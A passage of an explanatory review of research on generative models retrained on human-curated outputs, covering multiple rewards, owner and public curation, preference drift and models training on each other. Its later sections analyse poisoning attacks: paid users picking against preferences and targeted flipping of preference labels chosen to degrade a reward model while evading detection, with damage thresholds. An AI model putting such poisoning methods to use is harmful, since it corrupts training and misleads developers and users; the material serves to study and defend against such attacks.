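They also selected images with three learned reward models of human taste: PickScore, ImageReward and LAION's aesthetic predictor. FID ended at roughly 60 to 72 with one reward model, 52 to 58 with two and 44 with all three. Outputs continued to vary on a given reward mainly if that reward was used for selection. With only PickScore and ImageReward, variation in the aesthetic score fell about as far as it did with a single reward. Alternating between rewards therefore does little to protect tastes that none of them represents.

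In one text experiment, GPT-2 learned from two rewards that favoured different answer lengths. The further apart the two target lengths were, the more varied the answer lengths remained. Each reward fell in proportion to the distance from its target, and with rewards of that shape, an intermediate length always fails the test for compromises.

In the other, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, went through 30 rounds of 500 answers each. Selecting only for helpfulness made the answers less safe, and selecting only for safety made them less helpful. Alternating between the two kept both scores fairly high. It also left about 60 per cent of the word pairs in the answers distinct, compared with 47 to 49 per cent under a single reward. But an answer can be both helpful and safe, so the model may have learned good compromises rather than two separate regions.

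### When an owner filters before the public

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, study two curators of a model's outputs. The model's owner first retrains it on a selection of its outputs. The public then selects from the new model's outputs by sharing or upvoting them, and these picks join the data for the next round. Both choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards r_O for the owner and r_P for the public. The paper describes three long-run outcomes, which depend on how the two sides' top-ranked outputs overlap.

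If both sides rank the same outputs highest, the model eventually produces only those. For example, if the owner and the public both like portraits best, the model ends up producing only portraits. Falahati and colleagues call this the consensus trap, because agreement speeds up the loss of variety.

If the owner's and the public's top-ranked outputs partly overlap, only the overlap survives. Suppose the owner's joint favourites are landscapes and portraits, while the public's are portraits and animals. Portraits survive, and both landscapes and animals disappear.

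According to the paper's theorem, if the owner's and the public's favorite outputs do not overlap, the owner determines which outputs survive and the public only chooses among them. Suppose the owner likes landscapes and portraits equally, but the public likes animals best and portraits second. The theorem predicts that the model will produce only portraits.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the update formula. With large K, the owner's selection multiplies each output's frequency by exp(r_O), up to a common factor, and the public's selection multiplies it by exp(r_P). If the next round starts from the public's picks, the combined effect is

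new p(x) is proportional to old p(x) × exp(r_O(x) + r_P(x)).

The loop then behaves as if it had a single reward equal to the sum of the two, and the order of selection makes no difference. The following rewards fit the example.

| | Owner's reward | Public's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Portraits | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Animals | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The formula predicts that animals will take over, because the public cares more about them than the owner cares about avoiding them. If the owner's rewards were three times as large, the sums would be 3, 4 and 3, and portraits would win. The outcome here depends on how strongly each side selects, and going first gives the owner no advantage. The example also casts doubt on another theorem in the paper, that neither side can gain by misreporting its reward, because an owner who reported rewards three times too large would get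 portraits instead of animals.

The experiments don't resolve the conflict. In a two-dimensional test where the owner and the public preferred circles that didn't overlap, the points ended up in the owner's circle, as the theorem predicts. But the owner chose 100 points from a dataset of at least 1,000, while the public chose 50 from 200. The owner's stricter selection could explain the result, and the paper reports no run in which the public chose first.

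In a second test, GPT-2 generated short sentences whose average length settled at around four words. The paper's description of the set-up gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words and the public's as five or six, so four would be a compromise outside both ranges. But the results section gives the owner's range as three to four words, which would support the theorem.

### The impossibility theorem

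*The Alignment Game* also contains an impossibility theorem. If the owner and the public have different top-ranked outputs, the loop cannot have all three of these properties:

- **Variety:** outputs that only the owner ranks top and outputs that only the public ranks top both keep a positive share for ever.
- **Equal influence:** swapping the two sides' rewards leaves the final model unchanged.
- **Independence from the starting point:** any two first models that can produce every output lead to the same final model.

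In outline, the proof follows from the three long-run results. If the two sides' top-ranked outputs overlap, only the overlap survives, and if they don't, the public's favourites disappear, so variety fails in both cases. In the second case, swapping the rewards would also change whose favourites survive. The starting point matters whenever several surviving outputs are equally good for both sides, because they keep their original proportions, as in a loop with a single reward.

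The theorem assumes exact training, fixed rewards and two Bradley-Terry selections in sequence. It also assumes that the original data becomes a negligible part of the total, so reference data can't preserve variety.

Falahati and colleagues extend the conclusion to any repeated curation based on Bradley-Terry choice, but the alternating loop from their other paper is a counterexample. Suppose there are two outputs, A and B, and two groups that each make half the picks, one preferring A and the other preferring B by the same amount. At large K, the model settles at half A and half B from any starting mixture that contains both. Both outputs survive, and swapping the rewards changes nothing, so all three properties hold. The starting mixture would matter again if each group had several equally good favourites.

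### Why variety survives in one loop and not the other

The two papers reach different conclusions because alternating selection averages the weights from the two rewards, while sequential selection multiplies them. Suppose an output has a weight of 3 under one reward and 0.2 under the other. Equal alternation gives it a weight of 1.6, so it becomes more common. Sequential selection gives it a weight of about 0.6, so it becomes rarer. Pleasing one group can therefore be enough for an output to survive alternation, whereas in sequential selection it has to be selected by both groups.

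*Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models*, a thesis that combines the two analyses, concludes that the order in which preferences apply is critical. At large K, the formulas support the narrower claim that it matters whether an output must pass one selection or two, but not which of the two comes first.

A commercial service is likely to combine both kinds of selection: users with different tastes make the picks, and the company filters what they see or what it keeps. Variety then depends on how strict the company's filter is. In the original example, with a 60/40 split and a reward ratio of 4, the users' picks make rare watercolours 1.75 times as common in each round at large K. Watercolours can survive a company filter that favours oil paintings by a reward ratio below 1.75, but a stricter filter eliminates them, even though 40 per cent of the picks come from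 people who like them best.

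## When users and other models respond to the model

The results so far assume that users' preferences are fixed. But people who keep seeing one kind of output may come to like it more, so a generator can change the preferences used to select its training data. Wei and colleagues model this feedback. As evidence that it happens, they cite a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues, in which writing with an opinionated AI assistant shifted people's views on the topic they were writing about.

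### How preferences and the model change together

In this model, every output x has a list of features f(x), such as the probabilities that an image classifier gives to each of ten subjects. Users' preferences are a list w with one number per feature. The reward r(x) comes from multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and it always lies between −1 and 1. Users follow Bradley-Terry choice with the reward multiplied by τ, so a higher τ means that they choose the better output more consistently. Each round then changes both the model and its users:

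new p(x) = (1 − η) × reference p(x) + η × old p(x) × H(x),

new w = (1 − β) × old w + β × average features of the new model's outputs.

The first line is the familiar update for a loop with curated share η. In the second line, β sets how far preferences move each round towards what the model shows, so preferences never change if β is 0.

Suppose a model produces 80 per cent oil paintings and 20 per cent watercolours, and users slightly prefer watercolours, with preference numbers of 0.6 and 0.4. With fixed preferences and no reference data, watercolours would take over. If β is 0.1, τ is 1 and K is large, the share of oil paintings falls to a low of 73 per cent after four rounds. By then, seeing so many oil paintings has made users prefer them, and their share rises to 86 per cent after 10 rounds and 98 per cent after 15. If β is 0.01, preferences change too slowly to stop watercolours from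 taking over.

With β at 0.1, the loop ends with the highest possible reward under the users' final preferences and the lowest possible reward under their original ones. When preferences can drift, a rising reward doesn't show that the model is getting closer to what users originally wanted.

### Why the early leader locks in

Without reference data, the loop can end with the model producing any single output. If the model produces only that output, users can pick nothing else, and their preferences move towards its features until the two match. Which output the loop ends on depends on where it starts.

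If output types share no features, a type that users prefer to every rival, and that is at least as common as each of them, can't lose its lead. Selection makes it more common relative to its rivals. The average features of the model's outputs are then closest to that type's, so users still prefer it after the next preference update. This repeats every round, and the type eventually takes over. The oil paintings show that a type can also take over with only one of these advantages, but the outcome then depends on β, τ and the size of each advantage.

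Wei and colleagues prove a narrower result that also shows how fast the rivals decline. If one output is dominant enough and preferences are close enough to its features, its rivals' total share shrinks by at least a fixed factor every round. For types that share no features, the theorem requires the leading type to start with more than 87.5 per cent of outputs, even when K is large. With four outputs per screen and τ at 5, it requires about 99.99 per cent. The theorem does not cover lock-in from a more even start, as in the experiments below, but this follows from the simpler argument.

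The exception is outputs with identical features, which always tie in reward and can survive together.

### Drifting preferences on CIFAR-10

Wei and colleagues tested the loop with simulated users and an image generator trained on CIFAR-10. In each of 20 rounds, the generator produced 10,000 images, the users' choices reduced these to 5,000, and the researchers fine-tuned the generator on 5,000 images in total. They set τ to 5 and β to 0.01, and used the large-K limit.

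All ten classes started at around 10 per cent. When the simulated users initially preferred airplanes and training used no reference data, airplanes rose to more than 95 per cent. When users initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. Fine-tuning again changed the generator much more slowly than exact training, which would have brought the preferred class to 94 per cent after a single round.

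These runs are a weak test of drifting preferences. With β at 0.01, 82 per cent of the original preference remains after 20 rounds, so the results mostly match those with fixed preferences. In a run with β at 0.3, preferences first moved towards the generator's nearly even mix, which weakened selection. As airplanes became more common, preferences moved back towards them and the concentration resumed. Faster drift therefore delayed lock-in but did not prevent it.

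The speed also depended on the type of generator. With a different image model, airplanes reached 58.3 to 59.0 per cent after 10 rounds in three runs, and the pictures became blurry. GPT-2, retrained on its own news articles, produced more than 90 per cent sports news after 10 rounds when users initially preferred sports.

Adding real images as reference data changed the outcome. When 90 per cent of the images in each round were real (η = 0.1), the classes stayed close to uniform, whether users initially preferred airplanes or cats. When η was 0.5, the share of airplanes levelled off at around 50 per cent.

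### How much reference data gives a single outcome

Wei and colleagues prove that the loop reaches the same final model and the same final preferences from any start if

η × (Lp + 2Lw) < 1, where

Lp = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) and Lw = 2τ × e^(4τ).

Lp limits how strongly a change in the model affects the next round's picks, and Lw does the same for a change in preferences. When the condition holds, the gap between runs from any two starting points shrinks every round until they meet.

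At τ = 5, the value used in the experiments, Lp is about 0.97 billion and Lw is about 4.9 billion. The condition then requires η to be below about 10^−10, or fewer than one pick per 10 billion training examples. The run used η = 0.1, about a billion times the limit, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

The run alone doesn't establish a single long-run outcome either. With uniform reference data and η at 0.1, the update formula keeps every class between 9 and 19 per cent whatever users prefer, so the classes would have stayed fairly even with or without such an outcome. Preferences had also barely begun to converge after 20 rounds, since at a β of 0.01 the original preference takes about 460 rounds to fade to 1 per cent.

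But the theorem's limit is far too strict. The results below come from solving the two update formulas directly for ten classes with no shared features, uniform reference data and large K.

| τ | Limit on η in the theorem | η below which there is one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 (reward ratio of up to 4) | 0.0005 | 0.72 |
| 5 (reward ratio of up to 148) | 0.0000000001 | 0.43 |

An η of 0.1 is well inside the range where the loop has only one possible outcome, but when τ is 5, an η of 0.5 is outside it. The loop can then settle with about half its outputs in whichever class users initially preferred, or with all ten classes equal if they had no preference. The share of airplanes levelled off at around 50 per cent, which fits this calculation, although fixed preferences would produce a similar figure. Values of η between 0.3 and 0.75 looked reasonable for fixed preferences, but the upper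 part of that range allows partial lock-in if preferences are strong and can drift.

The drawback of having a single possible outcome is that the final model no longer depends on what users originally wanted. If the reference data is uniform and the ten classes differ only in name, that outcome must be an equal share for each class and users who like them all equally, so the initial preference for airplanes disappears. Reference data therefore prevents lock-in by gradually replacing users' original tastes with ones that reflect the mix the developer chose.

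### Choosing reference data to protect particular outputs

Since the reference data has so much influence, Wei and colleagues propose designing it to keep chosen types of output above a minimum share at the lowest cost. An output type always keeps at least 1 − η of its share of the reference data, so guaranteeing a minimum share m requires

share of the reference data ≥ m / (1 − η).

For a given η, finding the cheapest mix that meets all these requirements is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The method solves it for many values of η and chooses the cheapest result.

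The researchers tried this on CIFAR-10 with users who initially preferred airplanes. They set a minimum of 8 per cent for frogs, horses, ships and trucks. They assigned each image in these classes a cost of 25 to 30 units, compared with 1 unit for airplanes and automobiles and 11 to 16 for the other four classes. The table gives the cost per round and the shares after 20 rounds.

| Reference data | η | Cost | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks |
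|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5 | 41,000 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Designed | 0.67 | 44,043 | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |
| Uniform | 0.2 | 65,600 | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |

The designed mix met all four minimums and cost about a third less than the uniform mix that also met them. Almost all of its cost is unavoidable, because eight per cent of 5,000 training images is 400, and buying 400 images of each protected class costs 44,000 units whatever the value of η. The remaining 43 units went to a few automobile images.

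The designed reference data requires less because it contains no birds, cats, deer or dogs, so those classes could disappear if users stopped picking them. Guaranteeing 8 per cent for each of the ten classes would require 65,600, the same as the uniform data at η = 0.2.

The search also raises η as far as the minimums allow, which makes the loop more prone to lock-in among the unprotected classes. Lowering η from 0.67 to 0.2 would add only about 5 per cent to the cost. However, the lowest-cost mix at 0.2 is 60 per cent automobiles, because the method fills the rest of the mix with the class that has the lowest cost. A developer who wants a varied model has to set a minimum for every class that matters.

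If the model learns its training data perfectly, these minimums hold in every round and at any η, and this doesn't depend on the convergence theorem. They are less reliable when training is imperfect. In a test with GPT-2, the researchers wanted at least 15 per cent world news. The model had been producing only about 37.5 per cent of the amount the theory predicted, so they raised the target in the calculation to 40 per cent, but world news still reached only 14.0 per cent.

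### When two models train on each other's outputs

Both users and other models can respond to a generator. The Midjourney pictures in JourneyDB already influence other developers' image models. If Midjourney then trained on pictures from those models, its users' choices would come back to it in altered form. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* analyses this kind of loop for two models, here called A and B.

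Two models, A and B, each train on a mixture of real data, unselected outputs and curated outputs, and some of the outputs come from the other model. A and B have different users and therefore different rewards. If A's developer adds more curated outputs to A's training data, the effect on A's average reward after the loop has settled is called the self-influence, and the effect on B's is called the cross-influence.

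For a model on its own, more curation raises the reward as long as the picks push the model in the direction its users want. With two models, the first push also changes B, and B's new outputs then change A again. The formula for the self-influence combines these effects:

self-influence = 1/(1 − η) × g · (S d).

Here d is the direction in which the curated outputs alone would move A's parameters, and g is the direction that raises A's reward fastest. The matrix S converts d into the final change in A's parameters, including all the effects that return through B. The dot product is positive if the final change points at least partly towards g, and negative if it points away. The cross-influence has the same form, but uses B's reward and an extra matrix that converts changes in A into changes in B.

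More curation can therefore lower a model's own reward in two ways. The curated outputs may push A in the wrong direction from the start, for example because many come from B, whose users want something else. Or they may push A in the right direction at first, but the resulting changes in B then affect A and outweigh the first push.

To illustrate the second way, suppose A's users care only about warm colours, but the pictures they pick also tend to be sharper. Adding more picks raises A's warmth by 1 unit and its sharpness by 2. B learns from A's sharper pictures and returns pictures that are 0.6 units cooler for each unit of sharpness. The net change in A's warmth is 1 − (2 × 0.6), or −0.2, so the extra picks make A's pictures cooler.

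*When and How Human Curation Backfires* gives its own example, in which one model writes captions and another draws pictures. The picks push the caption model at a 45-degree angle to the direction of higher reward, yet the formula gives a self-influence proportional to −0.5. However, the formula describes a balance point that these models would never reach. When they take turns retraining, each round multiplies part of any deviation from that point by about −1.64, so they swing back and forth ever more widely.

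### What the theory assumes about training

The convergence proof requires enough real data in both models' training sets. It also assumes strong convexity, which means the training loss, as a function of the model's parameters, curves upwards by at least a minimum amount in every direction, like a bowl. The loss has a single lowest point, so each training set has exactly one best model, and a small change in the data moves that model only slightly. Neural networks don't have this property. Many parameter settings can fit the same data equally well, and training can end at any of them.

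The proof covers only weak interactions, even where the assumption holds. For pairs of models like those in the caption example, its convergence condition implies that a change in A returns through B at less than one sixteenth of its original strength. Curation can then backfire only if the first push is almost at a right angle to the direction users reward, in which case it would have helped little even without the interaction. Loops with stronger interactions can still settle, as the warm-colour example does.

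The researchers also say that S and the related matrices are difficult to estimate accurately for large models. They suggest making small changes to the training mixture and measuring the effect. If curation appears to backfire, they suggest using more real data or fewer curated outputs from other models.

### Experiments with two models

The first experiment in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* used two simple models with 24 parameters each. Unlike the caption example, this loop settles. More curation for A raised A's reward at both weak (0.2) and strong (0.9) interaction strengths. It raised B's reward at 0.2 but lowered it at 0.9, even though the initial effect on B was helpful in both cases. The formula matched the measured effects. The experiment confirms that returning effects can reverse the cross-influence in a stable loop, but it doesn't show that they can reverse the self-influence.

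The second experiment used two image generators, A and B, trained on CIFAR-10. A's simulated users preferred warm colours and B's preferred cool ones. In each round, both models trained on 8,000 images, half curated and half real. The researchers then added 2,000 curated images to A's training set, raising its curated share from 0.5 to 0.6, and compared the rewards after 54 rounds. They repeated this for six combinations of how much each model took from the other.

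In the four combinations where A took at most 30 per cent of its generated images from B, more curation raised A's reward. In the fifth, where A took more from B and B took less from A, more curation lowered A's reward and raised B's. In the sixth, where A took 70 per cent from B and B took 80 per cent from A, both rewards stayed low and more curation made little difference.

The extra images came from the two models in the same proportions as before, so when A relied heavily on B, "more curation" also meant more images from a model whose users wanted cool colours. Adding them reduced the share of real images from 50 to 40 per cent. The reversal therefore doesn't show that more picks from A's own outputs alone would have harmed A. A developer can reduce the risk by recording where each training example came from and adding only picks from the model being trained.

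B's results show how strong the influence can be. In one combination, A trained only on its own curated outputs and real images, while all of B's curated images came from A. B's pictures gradually turned warm, against its own users' preferences. Many also became blurry and almost a single colour, because that was the easiest way to maximise the artificial reward. The researchers describe the set-up as a stress test, and its results are better evidence that curation can backfire than of how often it would.

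A third experiment suggests that testing a model only on its intended task can miss changes caused by another model. It used two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. One learned to summarise long articles and the other to paraphrase short texts, but each trained entirely on data from the other. Their rewards on their own tasks hardly changed, while each improved on the kind of text the other handled.

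*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) examines larger groups of models, which could interact in more complicated ways. Wei and colleagues leave open the similar question of whether groups of users with different tastes would stay apart or converge if they all drifted towards the same model's outputs.

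## What dishonest picks and flipped labels do to the loop

The results so far assume that people pick the outputs they like, even if their tastes differ or change. Someone who wants to damage a model can instead pick outputs that other users dislike. Wei and Zhang study a scenario in which a company shows a rival's outputs to its own customers to learn what people prefer, then pays others to choose against those preferences on the rival's platform.

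The paid users need no access to the rival's data or computers, because they choose between outputs through the same interface as everyone else. The aim is to make the model drift from its users' wishes over many rounds, which is harder to notice than a sudden failure. Wei and Zhang mention Stable Diffusion and Midjourney as an example of competing platforms, but the scenario is hypothetical and they report no case of a company doing this.

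### How dishonest picks change one round

The dishonest share φ is the fraction of picks made by people who want to mislead the model. Their choices follow a dishonest reward s(x), just as honest choices follow the true reward r(x). The dishonest reward describes what these users pick, which may differ from what they like. Both φ and s can change from round to round.

Each pick follows r with probability 1 − φ and s with probability φ. If K is large, training is exact and the loop has no reference data, then

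new p(x) = old p(x) × [(1 − φ) × exp(r(x)) / average of exp(r) + φ × exp(s(x)) / average of exp(s)].

Multiplying both sides by exp(r(x)) and adding up over all outputs gives the new average of exp(r). The honest part contains the average of exp(r) squared, which equals the variance plus the square of the average. The dishonest part contains the average of exp(r) × exp(s), which equals the covariance plus the product of the two averages. After simplifying,

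change in average of exp(r) = (1 − φ) × variance of exp(r) / average of exp(r) + φ × covariance of exp(r) and exp(s) / average of exp(s).

The covariance is positive if dishonest users tend to favour the same outputs as honest users, and negative if they tend to favour the opposite ones. The first term, the honest users' contribution, can't be negative, so the true reward can fall only if the covariance is negative and the second term outweighs the first.

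Suppose a model produces a better and a worse type equally often, exp(r) is 4 for the better type and 1 for the worse, and 30 per cent of picks come from people with exactly reversed tastes. The average of exp(r) is then 2.5 under either set of tastes, the variance is 2.25, and the covariance between the two sets is −2.25. Dividing 2.25 by 2.5 gives 0.9, so retraining raises the average of exp(r) by 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.36, and the share of the better type from 50 to 62 per cent. With honest users only, that share would rise to 80 per cent.

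If the better type already makes up 90 per cent of outputs, the same users reduce its share instead of raising it. The honest term is now 0.15 and the dishonest term is −0.19, so the better type's share falls to 89 per cent. Dishonest users still make 30 per cent of the picks, and they concentrate them on the few bad outputs that remain.

Wei and Zhang give upper and lower bounds for any K, built from the same variance and covariance, rather than this exact formula. The lower bound fails when the covariance is positive. In the example above, if the supposedly dishonest users share the honest users' tastes and make half the picks, the average rises from 2.5 to 3.4 at large K, but the lower bound is 3.9. The exact formula still implies that a positive covariance raises the reward.

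### Which dishonest picks do harm

Random picks contribute zero covariance, because s is the same for every output. They multiply the gain from honest users' picks by 1 − φ but never reverse it. Even if 90 per cent of picks are random, the better type eventually takes over, but much more slowly.

Dishonest users can change what a model produces even when the covariance is zero. Suppose honest users like all of a model's pictures equally, and 5 per cent of picks come from people paid to favour pictures that show a certain product. Honest picks don't offset the paid ones, so pictures with the product become more common every round and eventually replace the rest. Users might object to a model that advertises in every picture, but the average true reward would not reveal the change, because all pictures have the same reward.

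The covariance also depends on what the model currently produces, so its sign can change during the loop. Wei and Zhang conclude that the reward converges to its maximum if the covariance is positive, but this conclusion holds only if the covariance stays positive in every round. For example, a model's outputs might be 80 per cent bad, 10 per cent decent and 10 per cent good, with the following values.

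| | exp(r), honest | exp(s), dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 4 | 2 |
| Decent | 2 | 4 |
| Bad | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both groups avoid bad outputs, so the covariance starts at +0.8 and the reward rises quickly. A developer watching the reward in these early rounds would see only improvement. Once the bad outputs are gone, the groups disagree about the rest, and the covariance is negative. If φ is 0.4, the model settles at 80 per cent good and 20 per cent decent outputs.

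### How much damage direct picks can do

When picks go straight into the training set and dishonest users have exactly reversed tastes, the final share of the better type follows from the earlier formula for two groups of users:

final share = ((1 − φ)a − φ) / (a − 1),

where a is the reward ratio. A result above 1 means that the better type takes over completely, and a result below 0 means that it disappears.

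| Dishonest share φ | a = 2 | a = 4 | a = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 83% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 67% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Dishonest picks do no lasting damage if φ is at most 1/(a + 1). That threshold is 33 per cent for a reward ratio a of 2, 20 per cent for a ratio of 4, and just under 5 per cent for a ratio of 20. Up to the threshold, dishonest picks only slow the loop down. With a ratio of 4 and φ at 20 per cent, for example, the better type's share rises from 50 to 68 per cent in the first round, instead of to 80 per cent.

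The loop tolerates fewer dishonest users when honest preferences are stronger, because dishonest users with exactly reversed tastes are as inconsistent as honest users. Stronger preferences therefore make both groups more consistent. With a reward ratio of 2, a dishonest user who sees one output of each type picks the worse one only two times in three. People paid to do damage could pick it more often.

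If they pick a worse output whenever the screen contains one, the final share at large K is

1 − φ × a / (a − 1).

| Dishonest share φ | a = 2 | a = 4 | a = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 87% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 73% | 79% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 60% | 68% |

This is the most damage that direct picks can do at large K, because the honest picks alone keep the better type at this level. It matches the lower bound that Falahati and colleagues derived for two groups of users. When honest preferences are clear, the loss is only slightly larger than the dishonest share. With a reward ratio of 20, for example, dishonest users who make 20 per cent of the picks can spoil 21 per cent of the outputs. Each dishonest pick does more damage when honest preferences are weak, and at a ratio of 1.5 the loss is three times the dishonest share.

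The damage also depends on how many outputs users see. If they choose between two, the type that wins most of the mixed pairs eventually takes over, so a small attack has no lasting effect but a larger one can remove the better type altogether. Dishonest users with exactly reversed tastes must make at least half of the picks to have a lasting effect. Those who always pick the worse output need to make only 37.5 per cent of the picks when the reward ratio is 4, and 17 per cent when it is 1.5.

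### Why an attack looks like a minority

The update for dishonest picks is the same as the one for two groups of honest users who disagree, with q = 1 − φ. Falahati and colleagues interpret q as the size of a user group or as a policy choice about how much influence to give that group. The formula also applies if the second group is made up of paid saboteurs, because it depends only on what people pick, not on their motives.

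In the case where 30 per cent of picks favour watercolours, the model settles at 83 per cent oil paintings. The loop has protected a minority if the watercolour picks come from people who like watercolours, but has failed to remove outputs that nobody wants if the picks come from a competitor's employees. A developer who changes the selection rule to eliminate a 30 per cent group's favourites will remove the watercolours in both cases. Wei and Zhang raise the same problem with filters that discard unusual picks, since these filters can also remove the real preferences of minority groups.

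Telling paid users apart from an honest minority requires information that the picks don't contain, such as who made them. The timing of the picks may also help, since paid users can change what they favour from round to round, while a minority's tastes are probably more stable. A falling reward is not enough evidence of an attack, because *When and How Human Curation Backfires* shows that honest picks can also lower the reward when models train on each other's outputs.

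### How flipped labels take over the selection

Dishonest preference labels corrupt the loop by distorting the reward model. A label flip reverses a label so that the rejected output counts as the preferred one. If flips reverse the reward model's ranking of two types of output, every later selection favours the wrong type.

Suppose again that two types are equally common and that honest users prefer the better one 80 per cent of the time. Half of randomly drawn pairs contain one output of each type. If someone flips 20 per cent of labels at random, the better type wins 68 per cent of these mixed pairs. The reward model then learns a reward ratio of 2.1 instead of 4, but the better type still takes over.

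If all the flips instead fall on mixed pairs that the better type had won, the better type wins only 40 per cent of the mixed pairs, and the reward model favours the worse type by 1.5 to 1. At large K and without reference data, this cuts the better type's share from 50 per cent to under 2 per cent in ten rounds. The next table compares the long-run results when dishonest users make 20 per cent of the picks or someone flips 20 per cent of the labels.

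| Kind of manipulation | Final share of the better type |
|---|---|
| Direct picks with exactly reversed tastes | 100% |
| Direct picks, always of the worse type | 73% |
| Labels flipped at random | 100% |
| Labels flipped where it matters most | 0% |

Flipped labels sometimes do less damage than dishonest picks. If 30 per cent of labels come from people with exactly reversed tastes, and nobody chooses which pairs those people judge, the better type still wins 62 per cent of mixed pairs. The reward model then learns the correct order and the better type takes over. If the same people picked outputs directly, they would hold the better type at 83 per cent. A reward model follows the majority, so it removes the influence of any small group, dishonest or honest. But an attacker who can reverse the majority on the comparisons that matter controls the whole selection. Without reference data, even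 a weak reversal is enough if the loop runs for many rounds.

Wei and Zhang describe the attacker's task as an optimisation problem with two goals and a limit on how many labels the attacker can flip. The first goal is to make the covariance between the corrupted reward model's scores and the true reward as negative as possible. The second is to keep those scores close to an honest reward model's, so that the developer doesn't notice the tampering.

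The two goals conflict, because a reward model that ranks outputs in the wrong order also gives noticeably different scores. The attacker has to decide how much weight to give each. Finding the best set of flips is impractical because there are more than 10^200 ways to choose 200 labels out of 1,000, and judging each choice would require training a new reward model. Wei and Zhang therefore compare several approximate methods.

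### Experiments with flipped labels

The main experiments used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10. The simulated users ranked the ten classes in a fixed order, with rewards from 10 for airplanes and 9 for automobiles down to 1 for trucks. A classifier with 92.79 per cent test accuracy assigned each image to a class. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images. A reward model trained on new preference labels helped select 25,000 of them, and the researchers retrained the generator on that selection.

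With honest labels, the generator produced more and more airplanes. When the researchers flipped 20 per cent of the labels, chosen by a gradient-based method, the average reward fell steadily and the generator came to produce mostly horses, ships and trucks, the three least liked classes. The sample images remained recognisable.

Flipping 20 per cent of the labels at random gave inconsistent results. In one run, the reward rose slightly and then fluctuated, while airplanes and automobiles remained fairly common. The reward kept rising in the later rounds of a second run and gradually declined in a third.

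The researchers repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, which they gave rewards from 100 down to 1. The reward rose with honest labels and fell when they selected 20 per cent of the labels and flipped them. The attacked generator produced more images from the 40 least liked classes. The classifier that assigned the rewards classified only 73 per cent of test images correctly, so the reversal does not seem to require a nearly perfect measure of the reward.

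Wei and Zhang also measured the average reward after a single round on CIFAR-10 for several ways of choosing the flips.

| How the labels were flipped | Average reward |
|---|---|
| No flips | 6.36 |
| Gradient-based, attacker and target use different reward models | 5.65 |
| Gradient-based, attacker and target use the same reward model | 5.60 |
| First simple rule based on reward scores | 5.60 |
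| Second simple rule based on reward scores | 5.56 |
| Search through random sets of flips | 5.47 |

A generator that produced all ten classes equally often would have an average reward of 5.5. Honest selection raised the average to 0.86 above that level in one round, and the attacks removed between 83 and 103 per cent of this gain. Attacking one round therefore roughly cancelled the effect of selection, and in the longer runs repeated attacks reversed it.

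If users chose directly between pairs of images and 20 per cent of them had exactly reversed tastes, those users would remove 40 per cent of the first round's gain. The attacks on labels removed at least twice as much because the researchers could choose which labels to flip.

In this table, one simple rule did as much damage as the better gradient-based attack, the other did slightly more, and the search through random sets, which the paper also classes as a heuristic, did the most. This contradicts the paper's discussion of the table, which describes the simpler methods as weaker than the gradient-based ones and as leaving higher rewards. The appendix, however, notes that the heuristic attacks had lower rewards, although they left more automobiles, the second most liked class. The differences are small and the table has only one value for each attack, so it doesn't establish a ranking.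 It does suggest that an attacker wouldn't need the most sophisticated method or a copy of the target's reward model.

### Where the theory and the experiments differ

The theory describes a training set in which a fraction φ of the picks are dishonest. In the experiments, the attacker flips 20 per cent of the labels used to train the reward model, but that model selects all of the curated data. This corresponds to φ = 1 in the theory, with the corrupted reward model's scores as s. The honest users' term disappears from the formula, so the sign of the covariance alone determines whether the reward rises or falls.

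The steady fall in reward is therefore consistent with the formula, but it doesn't show what happens when honest and dishonest picks enter the training set together. None of the experiments put dishonest picks directly into training, so the only evidence for the limits on that damage is mathematical.

The simulated attacker also has more control than the paid users in the scenario. It can choose to flip any label in the set, including labels that honest users would have made. Paid users on a real platform control only their own picks on the screens they are shown. They might see few of the comparisons that matter most, which would make their influence closer to that of random flips. Wei and Zhang acknowledge that a real attacker may not know how many of its flips reach the training data.

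A fifth of all labels is also a large share. On a platform that collects a million honest labels per round, dishonest users would have to add 250,000 to reach it. Wei and Zhang conclude in their lay summary that "even small, targeted manipulations can gradually misdirect a model", but the lowest rate they tested was 20 per cent, so their experiments don't show whether 1 or 5 per cent would be enough.

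In another respect, the experiments may underestimate the risk. The algorithm in the appendix always labels the output with the higher true reward as preferred, although the main text describes Bradley-Terry choice, and real users are less consistent. If users always prefer the better output in a comparison, an attacker has to flip half of the labels to make the two outputs look equally preferred. If users prefer it 80 per cent of the time, the attacker can do this by flipping 30 per cent of all the labels, provided that every flipped label had favoured the better output.

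With enough labels, randomly flipping 20 per cent of them should weaken the reward model's preferences without changing their order, so the reward should keep rising. In one run it fell, which suggests that something else was adding errors, perhaps a small number of labels or imprecise training. The same errors could have affected the runs with chosen flips, for which Wei and Zhang show no repeats. But chosen flips lowered the reward with all five methods and on both image collections, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall result. Wu (2026) also found, in *Aligning to Illusions*, that some sets of swapped labels did far more damage to language reward models than others of the same size.

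### What real data can and cannot prevent

To test whether reference data protects the loop, Wei and Zhang mixed real CIFAR-10 images with the attacked selection in several proportions. The class proportions became more equal, as they are in the real data, but airplanes did not become the most common class. A test on two-dimensional points, in which the attacker flipped half of the labels, gave a similar result. They conclude that real data moves the model towards the real distribution but doesn't defend it against the attack.

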